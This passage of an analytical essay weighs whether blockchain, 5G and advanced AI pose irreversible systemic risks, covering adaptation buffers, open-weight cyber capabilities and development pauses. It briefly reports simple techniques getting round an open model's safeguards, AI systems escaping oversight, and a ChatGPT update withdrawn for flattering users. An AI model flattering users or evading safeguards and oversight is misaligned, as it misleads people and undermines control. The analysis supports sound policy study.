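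Regulatory coverage elsewhere is patchy. Payment Expert's *FSB warns ‘global’ crypto oversight is still local* (2025) reports that only 11 of the jurisdictions in an FSB review, or 39%, had final rules that address the risks of crypto-assets to financial stability. Even that figure is weak evidence of safety, since the FSB (2025) examined countries' progress on their rules, not how well the rules work.

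### How much of the economy depends on stablecoins

A run would do much more harm if people needed stablecoins for wages, rent or business loans, but so far few do. The FSB wrote in its annual report for 2025, as quoted by crypto.news, that crypto-assets and stablecoins are "not widely used in financial services supporting the real economy". CoinGeek's *BIS report flags stablecoins' flaws, dollarization risk* (2026) reports that people moved an estimated 28 trillion dollars in stablecoins in 2025, an amount the largest US payment systems for banks handle in less than three working weeks.

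The BIS also modelled what would happen if stablecoins grew to between 1 and 3 trillion dollars. Banks would have to pay more for deposits and would lend less, while the government could borrow more cheaply. In the main version of the model, the net effect on the economy was slightly negative. This supports the view that finance could adapt to stablecoins, as it adapted to money market funds and online payments. But the model assumes steady use of stablecoins, so it does not show what a run at that size would do.

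The hardest change to undo would probably be a slower one, in which people in a country with high inflation start to save and pay in dollar stablecoins instead of the local currency. The central bank would then lose much of its power to influence the economy, and it could not create dollars to rescue banks in a crisis. About 99% of stablecoin value is tied to the dollar, according to FSB figures that Swissinfo reports.

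Older forms of this problem show hysteresis. Peru ended its hyperinflation in the early 1990s, but Peruvians kept most of their bank deposits in dollars for more than a decade afterwards. Phone apps now make it easier to switch to dollars and may also make it easier to switch back, but people who have lost their savings once have good reason to wait.

### What is different about 5G

A mobile network consists of radio masts, which exchange signals with phones, and a core, which identifies users and directs their calls and data. In older networks, much of the core ran on specialised machines. The 5G core is a set of programs that can run on ordinary servers. An operator can therefore repair or change it quickly and remotely, but a bad update or an intruder can also reach the whole network quickly.

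5G can also connect many more devices than 4G. Its designers aimed for a million per square kilometre, about ten times as many, so that the network could serve meters, sensors and machines in addition to people. An operator can divide one physical network into several virtual ones, or "slices", for customers such as hospitals and factories. The slices are separate in software but may share the same masts, cables and servers.

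Five companies supply almost all the world's mobile radio equipment: Huawei and ZTE from China, Ericsson from Sweden, Nokia from Finland and Samsung from South Korea. A flaw in one company's products could therefore affect many countries, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update affected airlines and hospitals at the same time.

Other infrastructure comes to depend on 5G because sharing a public network is cheaper than building a private one. European railways, for example, plan to replace the ageing radio system that trains use for signalling and emergency calls with one that uses 5G technology. The World Economic Forum's *Future Series* (2020) describes devices, networks and services as increasingly interdependent because they run on shared infrastructure, and predicts that this will overwhelm many current defences. That forecast is too general to test, but the point about interdependence is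 sound. Mobile networks and power grids depend on each other, so a failure in one can bring down the other.

### What it costs to replace a supplier

Several governments have decided that Chinese equipment makes their networks too vulnerable to spying or sabotage. The attempt to remove it is the best available evidence of how reversible a choice of supplier is.

In March 2020, the US Congress passed a law to help smaller operators "rip and replace" equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but the approved costs came to $4.98 billion. With about 40% of the money they needed, some rural operators said they might have to shut down parts of their networks. In December 2024, Congress let the regulator borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The full funding came almost five years after the law, although the technical work at each operator should take much less time.

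Britain decided in July 2020 that operators must remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government estimated that this decision and earlier restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to 2 billion pounds, or about 30 pounds per person. It later postponed the deadline for the network core from January to December 2023. In late 2026, operators have one year left to remove Huawei from the rest of their networks.

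The EU agreed on joint 5G security guidelines in January 2020, but by June 2023 only 10 of the 27 members had used their powers to restrict or exclude risky suppliers. Under a July 2024 agreement with the government, German operators must remove Huawei and ZTE parts from the 5G core by the end of 2026, and the two companies' management software from the rest of the network by the end of 2029. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed binding EU-wide rules that would give mobile operators three years to remove key components made by suppliers it lists as high-risk. Governments and the European Parliament still had to agree to the rules.

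A rich country can thus replace a major supplier in about five to eight years, at a cost that is large for the operators but small for the economy. Operators would have paid part of that cost anyway, since they replace most of their equipment every decade or so. But early 5G equipment often had to work with 4G equipment from the same maker, a mild form of lock-in that forced some operators to replace both.

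The conclusion changes if there is less time to adapt. If a war or trade embargo suddenly cut off spare parts and software updates, a country might have months instead of years, which is too short to retrain enough engineers or build enough equipment, however much it spent. Removing Huawei makes the equipment more trusted, but it also leaves most European operators with two main suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia, and so with fewer alternatives if one of them runs into trouble.

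### When a national network fails

On 8 July 2022 the Canadian operator Rogers lost its entire network. More than 12 million customers had no mobile, internet or home phone service for up to 26 hours. Many people could not reach 911, and debit card payments failed across the country. Rogers's engineers had trouble communicating because they relied on the same network.

The outage began during an upgrade, when staff removed a filter from the equipment that directs traffic and a flood of data overwhelmed the core. The damage spread widely because Rogers ran its wired and wireless services through the same core. An older part of the network failed and 5G was not the cause, but the case is relevant because 5G encourages this kind of sharing.

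Canada adapted afterwards. Within two months the main operators had agreed to carry each other's emergency calls and help each other in a major outage. Rogers said it would spend about 250 million Canadian dollars to separate its wired and wireless cores.

A harder test came on 12 December 2023, when Russian hackers wiped thousands of virtual servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest operator, which had about 24 million mobile customers. Ukraine's security service said the attack had destroyed the operator's core. Kyivstar had no commercial 5G network, but a 5G core that runs as software on servers is exposed to the same kind of attack. The company restored many services within days and all of them by 20 December. In the meantime, many customers used SIM cards from rival operators, whose networks still worked.

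Norway's civil protection agency treats a function as critical if losing it for seven days or less would threaten people's basic needs and strain emergency resources, according to *Samfunnssikkerhet mot 2030* (Sellevåg, Brattekås and colleagues, 2020). Mobile communications would probably meet that standard if every operator failed at once. In Canada and Ukraine, one operator failed in each case while others kept working, so neither case shows how long a society could manage without any mobile network.

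### Claims that 5G harms health

Some people believe that 5G irreversibly damages human health. This claim needs separate treatment because such harm could occur even if the network worked perfectly.

The physics gives little reason to expect it. Radiation such as X-rays can damage DNA because each packet of its energy is large enough to knock electrons out of molecules, which takes roughly 10 electronvolts. At 26 gigahertz, one of the highest frequencies in use for 5G, a packet carries about 0.0001 electronvolts, about 100,000 times too little. A stronger signal contains more packets, but each carries the same energy. But radio waves can heat the body, as a microwave oven heats food, so international guidelines limit the power the public may absorb to 0.08 watts per kilogram of body weight, averaged over the whole body. That is one fiftieth of the level that raises body temperature by about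 1°C.

In a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization, Ken Karipidis and colleagues examined 63 studies of cancer in people exposed to radio waves. They found that mobile phone users were no more likely than others to develop glioma, a common type of brain tumour, with an estimated relative risk of 1.01 (plausible range 0.89 to 1.13). They also found no increase in risk among people who had used phones for ten years or more. A phone held against the head usually exposes its user to much stronger radio waves than a distant mast does, so this is fairly good evidence about masts too.

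The animal evidence is less reassuring. In 2025 Meike Mevissen and colleagues reviewed 52 studies for the WHO and judged with high certainty that radio waves had increased two kinds of tumour in male rats, one in the brain and one in the nerves of the heart. Much of the evidence comes from a large American experiment in which rats absorbed 1.5 to 6 watts per kilogram, 19 to 75 times the whole-body limit for the public, for about nine hours a day over two years. The exposed male rats also lived longer than the unexposed ones, for reasons nobody has fully explained. These results justify more research, but they do not show that people become ill at permitted levels.

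Neither review covers 5G in much depth, because most of the studies concern older networks. The lower 5G frequencies are close to those that phones and Wi-Fi have used for decades, so the older evidence is still relevant. The main gap in the evidence is at higher frequencies. Karipidis and colleagues reviewed 107 laboratory experiments above 6 gigahertz in 2021 and found no confirmed evidence of harm at low levels, but many of the experiments were poor. In the same year France's health safety agency, ANSES, considered new health risks unlikely at around 3.5 gigahertz and said it had too little data to judge 26 gigahertz. Waves at 26 gigahertz penetrate less than about a millimetre into the body, which makes effects on the brain or heart less plausible, but effects on the skin and eyes remain uncertain.

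A gap in the evidence can justify more research or, under some versions of the precautionary principle, a slower introduction of the highest frequencies, but it can't establish that irreversible harm is occurring. If researchers did find harm, operators could turn down the transmitters within days, though that would not cure anyone who was already ill.

### What would change the verdicts

Whether blockchain meets the whole-system clause depends mainly on growth. CCN's *3 Stablecoin Risks Highlighted by IMF Financial Stability Report* (2025) reports the International Monetary Fund's view that the systemic effects of a forced sale would be "conditional on stablecoins' continued growth". The total value of stablecoins was about $300 billion in mid-2026, the same as a year earlier. A committee that advises the US Treasury had suggested it could reach $2 trillion by 2028. To reach that by the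 end of 2028, the market would have to more than double every year. At that size, issuers would hold about $1.1 trillion in Treasury bills if they kept the same share of their money in them, and a run would be a problem for the whole financial system.

Size alone would not make the damage irreversible, because a central bank can buy Treasury bills in any quantity. People would also have to lose their other ways to pay. If most wages and bills were paid in stablecoins and banks closed their current payment systems, a failed coin could stop a country's payments and leave nothing to replace the coin. A small country with a weak currency could reach that point long before the United States does, and its central bank could not print the dollars it would need. The share of a country's wages, prices and savings in dollar stablecoins is therefore a better warning sign than the worldwide total. That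 share is hard to measure now because issuers don't know where their customers live. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that the FSB plans further work on monitoring such cross-border weaknesses.

A failure of the cryptography would be more sudden. Blockchains use digital signatures to check that the owner of a coin has approved a payment. If someone with a powerful quantum computer could forge those signatures, the network would accept thefts as valid payments. Users could agree to restore the old balances, as they did after the DAO theft, but only if they could tell thefts from genuine payments.

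5G already meets the whole-system clause, so whether it counts as a systemic risk depends on whether countries keep other ways to communicate. Operators in many countries have switched off their 3G networks, and some have also closed 2G. If they later retire 4G, and if railways, hospitals and power companies give up their separate radio systems, a fault in 5G could leave them with nothing to fall back on. The danger would be greater if all the operators in a country bought their core software from the same company, because one flaw could then disable them all. Governments could find out how close they are to having no fallback by running drills without any mobile network.

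The conclusion about 5G's health effects would change if good studies found more disease in people exposed to it at permitted levels. But the harm would count as systemic only if it was widespread enough to stop a society from doing something essential. A small increase in a rare cancer would be irreversible for the patients and a strong reason to tighten the limits, but it would not overwhelm a society's capacity to adapt.

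## Whether society can adapt as fast as AI changes

Countries have had years to adjust to blockchain and 5G. Many people who worry about AI say it will allow less time because it changes faster than society can adapt. These two speeds are measured in different units, such as benchmark points per year and hospitals protected per year. An analyst can compare them by picking one dangerous capability, such as breaking into a hospital's computers without human help, and measuring two periods in months. One is the time from the first clear sign of the capability until criminals can use it, and the other is the time it takes to protect the hospitals. If protection takes longer, adaptation has failed for that capability.

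The number of capabilities also matters. Suppose that a country needs a year to deal with each new danger and can work on three at once. It keeps up if two new dangers appear each year, but if four appear, its backlog grows by one a year. As in rate-induced tipping, the country falls behind because the dangers arrive too quickly, even though it could have dealt with any of them alone.

### How fast AI is improving

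One measure of how fast AI is changing is the loss in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the piece that comes next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. In natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.8 means that the typical probability of the right next piece rises from 37% to 45%. OpenAI links this seemingly small gain to new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

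METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated from these figures in November 2026 that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, data and computing power, would suggest a slowdown.

This doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that the loss barely differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years through later stages of training, especially by learning to reason at length before answering. So the slow period in METR's comparison was slow only on this measure. Toby Ord has also worried that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though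 OpenAI admits it has little test data.

A broader measure gives a smaller number. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's help with research explains much of the increase. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports METR's caveat that the speed-up may hold only for well-specified tasks that software can grade.

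Other evidence suggests progress is uneven. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, looked for an earlier acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models and found none on one of its four measures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the investor Ramez Naam, uses OpenAI's records of its staff's use of AI. In those records, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts implied.

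Even so, most forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026.

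These errors matter because people prepare for what they expect. If forecasters expect a capability in 2031, a hospital might plan to be ready by 2030, and it would be three years late if the capability arrived in 2027. Developers also don't always know what to warn people about. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026), OpenAI expects further abilities to emerge when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

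The speed of AI adoption has surprised people less than the speed of capability progress. Todd reports that AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. As most forecasters predicted, there have been no large effects on economic output or employment so far. Which speed matters depends on the danger. A cyberattack needs only one competent attacker, so it can follow soon after the capability becomes available. Mass unemployment would require many thousands of firms to reorganise their work, so it depends on how fast they adopt AI.

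### Avoiding, defending and remedying

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. They compare it to building defences against climate change rather than cutting emissions.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Safeguards and release rules act on the first two stages by changing the AI or who can get it, while adaptation acts on the last three.

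A criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to secret files. Bernardi and colleagues divide the company's possible responses into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes the attack harder to attempt, for example by keeping staff names and contact details private. Defence includes training staff to recognise such emails and letting only a few people open the files. Remedy limits the harm if the criminal gets in anyway, for example by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand so that the stolen files are less useful. The paper applies the same division to three larger threats.

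| Threat | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked media in an election | Make interference a crime | Label where images and recordings come from | Investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the election |
| Cyberattacks on power or water | Agree internationally to track and prosecute attackers | Use AI to find and fix flaws first | Keep backups and practise repairs |
| AI systems that make major decisions without oversight | Limit automation in high-stakes roles | Require human approval and audits | Remove harmful systems from power |

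Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and do not judge how well they would work. The last remedy looks doubtful because people can remove AI systems from power only if they still have enough power themselves, and they would lose that power in a gradual disempowerment.

The paper uses "resilience" for a society's capacity to adapt, which is "adaptive capacity" in the working definition. A resilient society can repeatedly assess a risk, choose a response, then carry it out and check the result. The time needed to complete this cycle is a reasonable measure of how fast a society adapts. It can take decades, as it did with measures against smoking, even after people widely understood the harm.

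Slow adaptation can also make damage irreversible. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms from AI may become permanent if they are left unchecked early on, even briefly. Their example is sudden job losses that lead to hardship and political instability, which would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time society has to adapt, from when people can clearly see a dangerous capability coming to when it is widely available.

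The buffer closes because any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper, even while the best models get more expensive. Bernardi and colleagues cite GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, a company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. Toner concludes that governments can't keep a fixed capability from terrorists indefinitely without watching more and more people. Nuclear controls would have the same problem if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in the soil of any large plot of land were enough.

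A society can lengthen the buffer between recognising an AI capability and that capability becoming widely available. Developers can keep their best models private for longer, or researchers can recognise capabilities earlier. The forecasting record suggests that researchers have a lot of room to improve. During the buffer, governments could stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic or help the operators of power and water systems strengthen their defences.

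Toner admits that buffers may be too short if several threats arrive within a few years, as in the growing backlog example. There would be no buffer at all if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in public use much better at hacking. The argument also doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

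### How long the buffers were in 2026

Researchers often estimate the buffer by comparing closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates the lag in general ability, as do Epoch AI and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's figures. For cyberattacks, Britain's AI Security Institute gives figures in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives figures from Epoch AI's cyber index, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarises a study by Lyptus Research.

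| Source | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General, since January | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General, December | 93 days |
| Lyptus Research | Cyberattacks | 5.7 months |
| AISI | Cyberattacks, July | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyberattacks, October | 6 to 7 months |

Lyptus Research also found that the length of attack AI can carry out has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models lag the best closed models by the same amount of time, so at any given time they can carry out attacks about half as long.

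AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its own measurements the buffer is shrinking. Losing a few months can make a large difference. If a fifth of the hospitals that still lack a new defence install it each month, 11% remain unprotected after ten months, 21% after seven and 41% after four. For only 11% to remain unprotected after four months, 43% of the remaining hospitals would have to install it each month, more than double the original rate.

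The lag is only a rough guide to the buffer. The buffer starts earlier if a developer warns people about a model before releasing it, and it may end later for attackers who can't afford the hardware to run a large open model. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup with at least 64 specialised chips to run it. The best open model that fits on one chip scored 40 on a general index, against about 63 for the top closed model. But attackers don't need their own chips if they can rent access to an open model from a company that runs it.

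Anthropic deliberately used one buffer in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in this comparison, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of two earlier open models. The number of vulnerabilities found is a limited measure of the defenders' progress, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone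 repairs it and users install the repair.

That last step has its own, shorter buffer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Publishing a fix before users can install it may therefore show attackers how to exploit the flaw.

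### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which The Next Web reported that security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before sites were fixed. TechTarget later reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others had temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation.

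Almost everything people did here counts as defence in Bernardi and colleagues' framework. The audits found the flaws, the fixes closed them, and the access limits made an attack less likely in the meantime. The danger was real, since attackers had a method that worked on the decoys within five days. Defenders can sometimes act within days too, at least when they find a flaw first and one group of maintainers can repair it for everybody.

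Five days without reports of mass attacks is weak evidence that none happened, because a careful intruder may hide for months. Nobody knows how soon attackers would have found the flaws by themselves, or how much AI sped up either side. The conditions also suited the defenders, since a website owner can often install an update in minutes, and a broadcaster can restrict access to its site for a while without much harm. A hospital may need months to test an update on its scanners, and it can't turn patients away until its software is safe.

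To learn whether defence usually keeps up, researchers would need three dates for each of many flaws: when defenders found it, when most systems had the fix, and when the first attack succeeded. If attacks increasingly succeeded before most systems had the fix, defenders would be falling behind.

### The argument that adoption will be slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society will have much more time to adapt than the speed of AI research suggests. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and their adoption, which depends on how fast people and organisations can change. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, and cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.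 They also compare AI to electricity, which took about 40 years to make factories much more productive because owners first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working.

Events since then support part of this. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* (2026), Hanania grants that people who predicted rapid gains in capability were right, which he says makes the lack of economic growth and job losses more puzzling. Todd forecasts that AI's share of work tasks will rise from 5.7% at the end of 2025 to 12% at the end of 2027. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will pass half around late 2031. That is fast for a technology, but it would still give governments about as much time as they have needed to replace Huawei's equipment.

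Narayanan and Kapoor have also said when their argument would stop applying. In November 2025 they published a joint article with writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that, in one version, ends in human extinction. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until systems can do almost everything people can, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon. They disagreed about how likely it is that they will arrive soon.

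The normal-technology view and Toner's overlap on policy. According to a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, people will misuse AI, but extraordinary government measures are extremely burdensome. Nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they were enforceable partly because bombs require enriched uranium. Toner expects dangerous capabilities much sooner, but also rejects permanent control over who can have them and prefers to strengthen society's defences.

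The argument from slow adoption works best when the organisation adopting AI also controls how quickly it does so. A hospital can test a diagnostic tool for two years before using it on patients. But it can't control when criminals adopt AI, and they can do so without safety trials or approval from a procurement committee. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, observes in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Adopting AI slowly protects the hospital from untested tools, but it also delays the hospital's defences against such attacks.

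Clem Delangue, who runs the AI platform Hugging Face, is more hopeful. Hugging Face used an open model to help defend itself during a breach, and Delangue says in the same article that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls that overstated. The claim may be true of companies that share software and update it automatically, as many websites do, but a successful defence helps much less where each organisation has to buy, test and install its own protection.

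### What a delay can achieve

Another way to close the gap is to slow AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve AI models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. METR was examining the company's data at the time and found the doubling of speed described above.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend). No incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued. In December the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

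A pause by one company would plausibly have only a small effect if other companies keep working. If one company would reach a capability in 50 weeks and a rival in 51, a six-week pause by the first delays the capability by only one week. Research that continues during the pause can also speed up later stages of development. Both problems would shrink if all the leading companies paused together and stopped research as well as training.

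A delay in training may not lengthen the buffer either. If a capability both appears and spreads six weeks later, defenders who wait to see it before they act have the same amount of time as before. The delay helps only with preparations that can start without seeing the capability, such as training more security staff or building a hospital's backup systems. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This pause could lengthen the buffer by letting defenders work with a model before the public can, but only until another company releases something similar.

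A single pause also has a different effect from a permanently slower pace. In the coastal town, the sea rose by 4 cm a year while residents could raise their houses by only 2 cm, so they flooded after 20 years. If the sea stopped rising for six weeks, the flood would be delayed by about 12 weeks, because residents would keep building during the pause. A permanent slowdown to 2 cm a year would prevent the flood, because residents could raise their houses as fast as the sea rose.

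OpenAI's proposal comes closer to changing the pace of AI development. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI wants leading developers to agree on limits, defined partly by pretraining loss, that none would cross until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Progress in AI would then have to wait for progress in safety, however long that took. One difficulty, as Mowshowitz notes, is that the same loss need not mean the same thing at two companies, because companies use different test data and divide text into pieces differently. Another is that the milestone concerns what developers can monitor, so a company could meet it while most hospitals were still unprotected.

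## Which changes brought by AI could be impossible to undo

If society adapts too late, it matters a lot whether people can still undo the change. Most of the harms that researchers call systemic risks from AI need not be permanent. For example, an employer can replace a biased hiring tool within months. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) uses the AI Act's definition to sort the risks described in 86 academic documents into 13 categories. Only one category, "irreversible change", includes irreversibility in its description. The other twelve, which include discrimination, economic disruption and environmental harm, do not meet the irreversibility clause as described, although particular cases could, such as a nuclear war that began with an AI error.

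Four kinds of change have a better claim to be permanent.

| Change | What people may be unable to undo | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of a model or discovery | Other people having it | The systems it threatens |
| Loss of human skill | The loss of everyone who could teach it | Skills that working people have let slip |
| Institutions that no longer need people | The loss of people's power to demand change | Most things, while institutions still need them |
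| Accumulated damage | A collapse that destroys the means of recovery | Most of the separate harms |

### Published models

A company can't withdraw an AI model once it has published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone may have copied them. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can withdraw the model whenever it likes. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to ChatGPT three days after releasing it, because the new version flattered users too much.

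Once a model's weights are posted online, it may be impossible to withdraw them. Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week, in March 2023, somebody posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people kept sharing them.

Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a dangerous model, and a government tries to persuade them all to delete it. If each person does so with a probability of 99.9%, ten copies survive on average, and the chance that none survive is about 1 in 22,000. People can copy and share the model again from a single surviving copy. Governments can still make a model harder to use, for example by forbidding companies to rent out computers that run it. That works best for very large models and will work less well as hardware gets cheaper.

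The best objection is that a release may only bring forward something that would have happened anyway. If a rival would have published a similar model five months later, defenders lose only those five months. This is a fair point about any single release, but every developer can make it, even if all of them together could have kept the capability closed for years.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

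People can't undo a discovery, but they can sometimes replace what it threatens. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results it had found using unreleased Claude models. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point nearest a given position, seem too hard even for quantum computers. Two US standards rely on such problems. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA creates digital signatures. NIST, the US standards agency, published both in 2024 to replace older methods that a large quantum computer could break.

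One of the papers describes a quantum attack that is asymptotically faster than earlier ones, meaning the number of steps it needs grows more slowly as keys get longer. Such an attack can still be useless in practice. To illustrate with invented formulas, suppose an old attack takes 2^n steps on a key of size n, and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³) steps. The new attack needs far fewer steps at n = 4,096 (2^1,728 instead of 2^4,096) but far more at n = 256 (2^512 instead of 2^256).

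The real attack has the same weakness. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that at the key sizes in the standards, the attack would need far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical (MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*). The group called the amount of computation "galactic" but expected someone to improve the attack soon (Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*). NIST reviewed the research and reaffirmed its confidence in the standards on 3 December (Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*). Anthropic was slightly more cautious, saying the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes these standards efficient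 (The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'*, 2026).

Nobody can erase knowledge of the attack, and some mathematicians are no doubt working to improve it, but computers can switch to other algorithms. NIST (2025) uses the term "crypto agility" for the ability to replace algorithms in software and hardware while operations continue. Knodel points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) that cryptographers have long designed their systems assuming that any algorithm may one day fail.

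Switching is still slow and expensive. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal systems to quantum-resistant cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. MeriTalk reports that agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems establish keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to switch everything else.

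A weakness in a cryptographic algorithm is far easier to deal with if someone finds it before people adopt the algorithm. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. No production system used HAWK, so nobody had to replace anything.

Switching encryption algorithms can't protect messages that someone has already copied. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and wait for a computer that can read it. Biometric Update notes that this is especially serious for fingerprints and faces, because people can't change them as they would a password. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is that some secrets will come out too early if x + y is greater than z, where x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years the switch takes, and z is how many years remain until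 a computer can break the old method. Suppose medical records must stay private for 30 years, a hospital needs five years to switch, and the computer arrives in 15. Records sent just before the switch should stay secret until year 35, but an attacker who has stored them can read them in year 15.

Publishing a cryptographic weakness seems to help mainly defenders when nobody can carry out the attack, because the flaw already existed and a criminal who found it would have kept quiet. This is less clear for attacks that might work. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, US officials' warnings on 2 December came from separate, unpublished discoveries at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Keeping such discoveries secret gives everyone time to switch systems, but if two companies have made them, others may soon do so too.

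### Skills that people stop using

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published some of the first clinical evidence that doctors may lose a skill by using AI. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the software, and compared 795 from the three months before its arrival with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

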